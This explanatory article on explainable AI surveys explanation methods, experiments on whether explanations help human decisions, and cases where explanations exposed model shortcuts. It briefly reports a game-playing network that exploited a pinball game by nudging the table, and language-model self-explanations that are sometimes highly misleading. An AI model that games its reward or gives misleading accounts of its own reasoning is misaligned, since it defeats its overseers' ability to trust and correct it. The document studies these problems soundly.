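# Cases in which explanations of AI decisions have improved safety, trustworthiness and fairness

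## What an explanation of an AI decision is and what it is asked to do

An explanation of an AI decision is any account of why an AI system gave a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score loan applicants, read scans and calculate benefits, and many of the models in these systems are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make their outputs understandable. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back at least to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a component that explained its advice.

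The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a deliberately wide definition. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as any "evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process", where the process includes the documentation and data behind the system. An explanation does not have to be correct, or even intelligible, to meet this definition.

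### One refusal, five explanations

In an invented case, Dana applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's scoring model gives her 564 points, but the bank lends only at 600 or above, so it turns her down. There are at least five ways to explain this decision.

The most direct is to read the model. That works if the bank uses an interpretable model, one simple enough that its own structure shows how each input changes the output. Dana's bank uses an additive model, in which

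score = baseline + one contribution per input.

The baseline is 620, the score of an average applicant. Each contribution is a fixed number of points multiplied by the difference between Dana's value and the average.

| Input | Dana | Average | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | £30,000 | £38,000 | +2 per £1,000 | −16 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 45% | 30% | −2 per percentage point | −30 |
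| Years in current job | 6 | 4 | +5 per year | +10 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 1 | 0.5 | −40 each | −20 |

The contributions add up to −56, and 620 − 56 = 564, with nothing left over because this sum is the whole model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe more flexible additive models, called generalized additive models, in which a curve replaces each fixed weight. A third missed payment could then subtract more than the first, and an analyst could still plot the effect of each input separately.

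A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Here, those numbers are the last column of the table. If the bank sent Dana only those four numbers, she would learn that her debt repayments counted against her the most. For images, the usual form is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the output.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as something a person can act on without knowing how the model works inside. Several apply to Dana. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 604 points and got the loan. With repayments at 27% of her income, she would have scored exactly 600. She would also have scored 600 with an income of £48,000 and everything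 else unchanged. This last case is somewhat unrealistic, because the same repayments would be a smaller share of a larger income. If the bank accounts for both effects, an income of about £38,300 is enough. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested calculating linked changes together.

Attributions and counterfactuals can single out different factors. Debt repayments have the largest negative number in the table, but if Dana reduced them to the average, she would have 594 points and the bank would still refuse her. The missed payment has a smaller negative number, yet removing it reverses the decision. The attribution compares Dana with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the cutoff. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a counterfactual's promised result holds only if the model is still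 the same when the applicant returns. Several counterfactuals are also usually true at once, so the bank can choose which to show. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman to raise her income and stay longer in her job, but doesn't tell her that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

The bank could also have a language model write Dana a letter that explains the decision, saying that her existing commitments are high for her income. She would find this easier to read than the table, and in her case it is true, but the method does not guarantee that. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the decision model has no such input. If the language model had also made the decision, it would be explaining its own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such self-explanations help predict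 how a model will behave, though some are highly misleading. On datasets about income and staff turnover, the inputs that mattered most to the model's answers were harder to explain.

Finally, the bank could disclose the formula and the data behind it. Dana might understand little of them, but a statistician working for her could recompute the score of 564, check the repayment figure of 45%, and ask what evidence supports a penalty of 40 points for a missed payment. With the records of other applicants, the statistician could also see which of them score below 600.

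### When nobody can read the model

Suppose the bank now replaces its score sheet with a model of several hundred decision trees. Its staff can no longer read off each input's contribution, so they need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average output, adds Dana's inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the output. It then averages these steps over every possible order (24 for four inputs), which gives each input's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of Dana's application, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the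 copies most like the original.

Both methods return a baseline plus contributions, as the score sheet does. For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP gives exactly the last column of the table. For a complex model, the explanation can be low in faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model actually computed. SHAP's contributions still add up to the model's output, so a correct total does not prove that the explanation is faithful. Phillips and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which they call explanation accuracy, from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a bank can be right to refuse Dana but give her a false explanation for the refusal.

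Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could closely imitate the first one's predictions using race. A judge who read the second model as an explanation would wrongly believe that the first model used race. A partial explanation can still be enough for a particular job, and Phillips and colleagues let the necessary detail vary with the audience, but someone has to check whether the missing part matters.

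SHAP and LIME can also have more specific problems. To calculate what the output would be without Dana's income, SHAP has to replace it with another value, and a common shortcut is to draw that value from other applicants as though the inputs were independent. Dana's income and her repayment share are not independent, so the method may run the model on combinations that no real applicant has. LIME relies on a straight line approximating the model well near Dana's case. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves say that if the model is highly non-linear even there, no faithful explanation of this kind may exist, and they suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the line fits.

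Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that none is free of assumptions of this sort. They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) went further in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proving that for reasonably rich classes of model, SHAP and methods with the same basic properties can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves. They advise deciding first what the explanation is for. Once the task is definite, running the model many times on suitably changed inputs can work better than a complex attribution method.

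An explanation can also mislead when it is faithful to its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable under retraining all at once. Its example, which is close to Dana's, is a credit model with income and debt-to-income ratio among its inputs. If the model is retrained on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. Each ranking can correctly describe its own model, but an applicant would be mistaken to take it as a fact about her finances.

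Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. The usual objection, which Mumuni and Mumuni repeat for complex tasks, is that these models are less accurate. Rudin answers that the difference is often negligible with well-prepared tabular data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came when people could interpret the results and then correct the data. The argument is strong for loan decisions based on a handful of inputs. It is harder to make for photographs, although Rudin holds that designers can build some interpretability into image models too.

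### Readers and goals

People other than Dana might also read an explanation of her refusal. The model's developer would read it to find faults. If six years in a job had added 200 points, something would be wrong with the data or the code. A loan officer who uses the score as advice has to decide whether to follow it in this case, and may know something the model has no input for, such as that the missed payment was a clerical error. An auditor looks at many decisions together. A court or regulator checks whether the bank followed the law, which may require it to give reasons.

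Dana, who was denied credit, may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again, the three aims that Wachter and colleagues list. The missed-payment counterfactual can help her contest the decision if the record is wrong, but it doesn't help her reapply, since she cannot undo a missed payment. Martens and colleagues also separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Even a faithful explanation answers only the first question, because the model's inputs may predict default without causing it.

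*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives a similar list of readers and warns that researchers developed many explanation methods mainly to help developers inspect models, so their value to anyone else is uncertain. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) also counts the deployer, here the bank, as a separate reader.

These people want explanations to serve four goals. The first is fewer errors, in the model itself or in the decisions that people make with it. The second is appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The third is accountability, which requires that someone can establish afterwards why a decision was reached and who must answer for it or put it right. The fourth is fairness, which requires that people do not fare worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex,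 whether the model uses it directly or through a proxy (an input that stands in for it, as a postcode can for race). An attribution may be a poor guide to fairness. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), SHAP can divide the credit between a protected characteristic and its proxies in a way that is technically correct but misleading about where the discrimination comes from.

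A reader's feeling of trust is not one of these goals, although Martens and colleagues list acceptance of AI systems among the purposes of explanations. Trust can grow just as well when the system is wrong, and people then follow its wrong advice, which is called overreliance. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a language model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Their judgements improved when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using uncertain language for uncertain answers. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now well out of date, but its finding is about readers as much as models.

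Trust is also an odd result to count, because the reader of an explanation may do nothing differently. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system, and collected 60 different actions, such as calling a pharmacist or messaging a colleague. One doctor, asked what would follow from seeing the variables the model used, said only, "I think I would trust the application more."

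Many controlled studies find that explanations add no benefit over the AI output alone, so a claim that an explanation helped needs evidence that the output alone would not have done as well. In a preregistered experiment with 320 people, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) found that written explanations did not make decisions more accurate, and that people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Some experiments have had better results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two of them and found that explanations helped people spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them classify the sentiment of a text, where the explanations added little to what people could already see for themselves.

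## Testing whether an explanation made the difference

Suppose Dana's bank wants to know whether explaining the model's scores improves its loan officers' decisions. It would have to randomly assign the officers to three groups, or arms. The first group decides without the model, the second sees its scores, and the third sees the scores with explanations. The difference in decision quality between the first and second groups measures the value of the scores. Only the difference between the second and third groups measures the value of the explanations.

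In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used this design with 300 people, who made 50 judgements each. Half used census data to judge whether someone had a high income. The other half used records from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system for US courts, to judge whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the model's prediction.

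On the income task, both groups with AI help were more accurate than the people working alone, but did not differ significantly from each other. On the reoffending task, the three groups did not differ in accuracy. Without the group that saw only the AI's output, the income results would have suggested that explanations improved accuracy, which Alufaisan and colleagues call a "reasonable but flawed inference". Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

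### Why accuracy is not enough

Three arms show whether decisions improved, but not how. For that, an experiment should report two rates:

correct advice followed = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations

wrong advice overruled = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Overreliance is whatever the second rate lacks of 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "under-reliance" for the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice.

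In an invented trial, the bank takes 100 old loans and asks officers to judge which borrowers repaid. The model is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. These are the average results in each arm:

| | Officer alone | With score | With score and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | – | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice overruled | – | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
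| Right decisions | 65 | 72 | 78 |

The explanation adds six right decisions, so a report that gave only accuracy would count it as a success. But the officers now accept 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 8. They have become more willing to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong, and this raises their accuracy because the model is usually right. They would do even better, with 80 right decisions, if they accepted every recommendation.

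The same change in behaviour would do harm with a weaker model. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the explanation adds 0.15 × *a* to the officers' share of right decisions and subtracts 0.30 × (1 − *a*). The gain and loss are equal when *a* is two-thirds. With a model that is right on only 60 of 100 loans, the officers' right decisions would fall from 69 to 66.

Adding the two rates is a quick way to check whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepts 90% of recommendations, whether right or wrong, follows 90% of the correct ones and overrules 10% of the wrong ones, for a total of 100%. A higher total is a sign that they can tell the difference. The officers' total is 135% with the score and 120% with the explanation, so the explanation made them worse at recognising the model's mistakes.

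An officer may also agree with the model without relying on it, because they may have reached the same answer independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore classifies cases by the person's initial answer as well as the advice and the final answer. If the initial answer already matches the advice, the case can't show whether the person relied on the advice.

### The record so far

The break-even point in the invented trial helps explain why early experiments were so encouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined studies that credited explanations with better decisions. In the ones it tabulated, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. For example, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the model was right 87% of the time. In a task like that, anything that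 makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no useful information.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time. Participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the AI. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. This is a stricter test than comparing with the recommendation alone, because a confidence figure is easy to provide and people can also use it to spot doubtful advice.

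On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence averaged 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted averaged 88%. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanations. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by about five points even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

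They also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI had low confidence in its recommendation. People agreed less with these recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve. When a question has four options, as the law questions did, a person who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

Some researchers use a proxy task instead of these decision experiments, asking people to predict the AI's decision from the explanation. Others ask people which explanation they trust or prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both substitutes in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged their fat content correctly 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

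In the proxy task, with 183 people, most participants trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and most of those who saw explanations trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. A designer who relied on this second group's trust or preference would have chosen the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's errors.

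This experiment also had all three arms, and here the explanations did help. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's answer, and 74% with both the answer and an explanation. The evidence for the six-point gain from explanations is weaker than it looks, because only 19 people were in the group without explanations and the significance test seems to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

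Their work also shows how easily measuring people's behavior can change it. When they asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, most preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations more carefully. They also cite an experiment in which people did best if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Recording initial answers to measure reliance may therefore improve people's decisions, so experimenters should record them in every arm that gets advice.

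In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give this question less attention.

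The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The analysis compares experiments that had explanations with separate experiments that didn't, so differences in task or participants could hide a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the effect of an explanation depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. An unremarkable average can also hide large effects in particular settings. In the factory and radiology trials in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), for example, experts did better with heatmaps than with the AI output alone.

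A newer analysis by the same researchers seems to reverse the result. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large). However, this again compares separate experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways that helped. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as hypotheses to test in new experiments.

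Haag (2025) examined explanations in classification tasks more directly in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*. People did better with explained AI advice, but the explanations were not the decisive cause of the improvement. The measured effect of explanations also varied with the studies' risk of bias, but hardly with the type of explanation. It is therefore safest to expect most of a new system's benefit to come from its output, unless a comparison with the output without explanations shows otherwise.

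### False explanations as a control

Even if people do better with an explanation than without one, its content may not be the reason. They might just spend longer on each case or feel reassured. Medical trials control for this kind of effect by giving some patients a placebo, and experimenters can similarly give some participants a false explanation.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, had 160 people sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the AI's answers. The answers were always right, but some explanations were incorrect and described features of another style. After 12 photographs, participants sorted six more without help and then described each style in their own words.

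| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy in main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

In the main task, people given correct explanations did significantly better than people given incorrect ones, so the content of the explanations mattered. People given incorrect explanations did about as well as those given only the answer, but their trust in the AI was slightly higher and close to that of people given correct explanations.

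The lasting harm is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. Spitzer and colleagues write that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but the group that received them did not score significantly lower than any other group on the last six photographs. The evidence of harm is clearer in the descriptions, where this group scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers. The experiment also could not measure overreliance, because participants never received wrong advice.

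### A parole experiment with random explanations

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that explanations can make decisions fairer as well as more accurate. They showed 48 people in the US invented parole candidates, based on COMPAS records, and asked them to grant or deny parole. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The order of the three conditions varied.

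The researchers created the recommendations and charts without using a model. They set half of the recommendations to be right and filled the charts with random numbers so that they could control exactly what participants saw. But this means that every chart was a placebo, and the study had no comparison group that saw genuine charts.

To measure bias, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for male and for female candidates, then averaged these gaps over all participants. They did the same for race. The average gap between the sexes fell from 24.5 points to 17.2 with recommendations and 11.0 with charts, which they interpret as a reduction in bias.

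However, an unbiased person would also produce gaps. Someone who judges four men and four women might by luck be right about three of the men and two of the women, a gap of 25 points. Since the measure ignores direction, lucky gaps in favour of men do not cancel out those in favour of women. More decisions make such gaps smaller, and the condition with charts had four times as many decisions as the one without AI.

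The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Accuracy was close to 60% in all three conditions, so suppose that every decision has a 0.6 chance of being right, whatever the candidate's sex. With *n* decisions, half about men and half about women, the standard deviation of the difference in accuracy is

√(4 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*) = √(0.96 ÷ *n*).

For 8 decisions this is 0.346, or 34.6 points. The average size of a normally distributed difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 27.6 points. (An exact count of the possible outcomes gives 26.7.) The same formula gives the other two conditions:

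| Condition | Decisions | Average gap expected from chance | Gap found by sex | Gap found by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.6 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Chance alone would halve the gap between the first row and the last, and the gaps in the study fell by slightly more than half. The study's gaps are all a little below the chance figures, probably because half the men and half the women had reoffended. Someone who granted parole to everybody would therefore be right about 50% of each sex and have no gap. Chance would also produce roughly the spread seen in participants' overall accuracy. Chance alone would give standard deviations of 17.3, 12.2 and 8.7 points, and the study reports 15.8, 11.6 and 9.6.

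Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues checked the effect of the unequal numbers of decisions with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many sets of random data. They found that the design added no significant variability. This cannot be right for the absolute gaps they report, which they adopted after pilot studies so that opposite biases would not cancel out. They may have got this result because the simulation kept the minus signs, in which case the average gap would be near zero for any number of decisions.

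The study's other group fairness measures have the same weakness. For example, the gap in false positives depends only on candidates who did not reoffend, and each participant in the condition without AI saw just two such men and two such women.

When participants decided alone, an average of 45% of their parole refusals were correct, meaning that the candidate had reoffended. This rose to 53% with recommendations and 63% with charts. The 45% is odd, because half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. The average may be low because some participants refused nobody and received a score of zero. Refusing nobody is more likely over 8 decisions than over 32.

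The experiment supports some smaller conclusions. Participants identified the amount of bias in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so many could read the charts. The charts made the tool significantly harder to use, and they did not improve overall accuracy or significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI. It remains unknown whether the charts made anyone fairer. Because the charts were random, the experiment could not have shown that a true account of a model's bias helps. Drawing eight balanced decisions per participant from each condition in the existing data could partly correct the comparison. A better experiment would use a model with a known bias and compare true charts with random ones.

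### Cases without a control group

Courts, crash investigators and auditors cannot run three-arm experiments. A judge does not hear the same case again without the explanation, and most of the cases that become well known are ones in which an explanation led to a result. The best substitute for the missing comparison is to establish from the record what people knew before the explanation, what it revealed, who acted on it, and whether another source would have revealed the same thing.

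In the earlier example of Dana's loan, she at first knows only her score and the cutoff. The bank then tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payment on her record. She sees that the entry is a clerical error and complains, and an employee corrects the record and approves the loan. An ordinary copy of her credit record would also have shown the missed payment, without any reference to the model. But she could learn only from the counterfactual explanation that this one entry had decided the outcome, and so was worth disputing.

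The order of events matters too. If Dana had complained about the missed payment before the bank explained its decision, the explanation may only have confirmed what she already knew. And if the employee had no authority to change the record, even a perfect explanation might not have got Dana the loan.

When an explanation seems to have exposed discrimination, a list of outcomes could often have done so instead. An auditor who has a bank's decisions and each applicant's sex can compare refusal rates without knowing how the model works. An explanation adds something only if it reveals what the list doesn't, such as which input produces the difference. A judge may also overturn a decision because an agency gave no reasons for it. Such a ruling shows that a duty to explain has legal force, but it isn't an example of an explanation helping, because the winning side didn't have one.

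Deciding whether another source would have been enough usually takes judgement. The best evidence is what happened to similar people who did not get the explanation. If other applicants with the same clerical error had their records corrected just as often after a routine complaint, the explanation probably made little difference to Dana. If their applications were still refused until an audit two years later, the explanation saved her a two-year wait.

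## Finding a hidden defect in a model before it is used

A developer who suspects a fault in a model can change the input, run the model again and see whether the output changes, which a court or a crash investigator usually cannot do. Knowing what fault to suspect is harder. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test data taken from the same collection as the training data. If that collection contains a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer for reasons unrelated to the task, the test data contain it too. A model that relies on the shortcut will score well and may fail only once people are using it.

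Researchers often call a model's reliance on the wrong cue the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer when he did not see the face. An explanation can help a developer find this defect if it shows what the model relies on and the person reading it can recognise that the cue is wrong.

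### An asthma rule in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that gives each input one weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

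The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

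The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. They could have corrected this, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they decided not to use the networks at all, because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to rate them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

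Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a readable additive model of the form

log-odds of death = baseline + one curve for each of 46 inputs + one surface for each of 10 pairs of inputs.

Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The asthma term was below zero, so the model had found the old pattern again, and this time anyone looking through the graphs could see it. These are the results on 4,352 test patients:

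| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The readable additive model was therefore slightly more accurate than the two unreadable models in the comparison. In the 1990s, a neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model was at most slightly less accurate than that network.

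In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended investigating before changing the model's terms for these conditions. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data had no patients in that range, apparently because whoever recorded the data treated those rates as normal and entered zero.

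An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not bias the average prediction, because each term averages zero over the training patients. Caruana and colleagues report no AUC for the repaired model, and it might well be lower, since asthmatic patients in the test data died less often. The unrepaired model is dangerous only for deciding who gets normal care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that it is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under that care.

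A plain table of death rates by medical condition would probably have shown the asthma pattern too, but not what a particular model had learned from 46 inputs together. Nobody seems to have asked about asthma until the rule appeared. No hospital used the neural networks on patients, so the harm avoided is inferred rather than observed.

### A tag on a horse and snow behind a wolf

Developers of image models mostly rely on heatmaps, because a photograph has no list of 46 inputs to read through. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models, a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, both trained to recognise objects in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on horses. The researchers made the heatmaps by working backwards through each model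 from its output score, dividing that score among the pixels so that the shares added up to the full score.

The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, because people do not look through thousands of benchmark photographs one by one.

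The researchers then tested what the heatmap suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from car to horse. These tests are much stronger evidence than the heatmap and need no explanation method, but without the heatmap the researchers would have had no reason to try them.

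The neural network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 types of object. They found it only after writing SpRAy, a program that groups a model's similar heatmaps together. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the software had padded the pictures, and the padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

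Lapuschkin and colleagues also describe a network that scored without limit in a pinball video game by nudging the table, without using the flippers. The heatmaps led the researchers to look at those games more closely, but they were less essential here because anyone who watched the network play could have seen what it was doing.

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, tested whether other people could discover such a defect in a model that the researchers had deliberately made bad. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the model had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions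 about the model before and after seeing LIME explanations for the same pictures.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but there was no comparison group, so some students might have thought of snow just from seeing the same ten pictures and hearing the same questions a second time. The task was also very easy. The shortcut was visible and easy to name, the two mistakes pointed towards it, and almost half of the students had already thought of it.

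### COVID-19 detectors that read the X-ray's markings

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Several had taken their positive images from one source, such as figures in scientific papers, and their negative images from another, often a single US hospital. A model could therefore tell positive images from negative ones by any difference between the sources, medical or not.

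DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. They used one dataset like those in the published studies and another whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. According to DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the models lost about 47% of their apparent skill in the first case and about 60% in the second. Simpler models did no better.

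An ordinary test on outside data, not an explanation, first showed that something was wrong, but the explanations helped to identify the problem. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. The researchers also trained a generative model to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as it should, but often added or removed the side markers too.

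They checked this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log-odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

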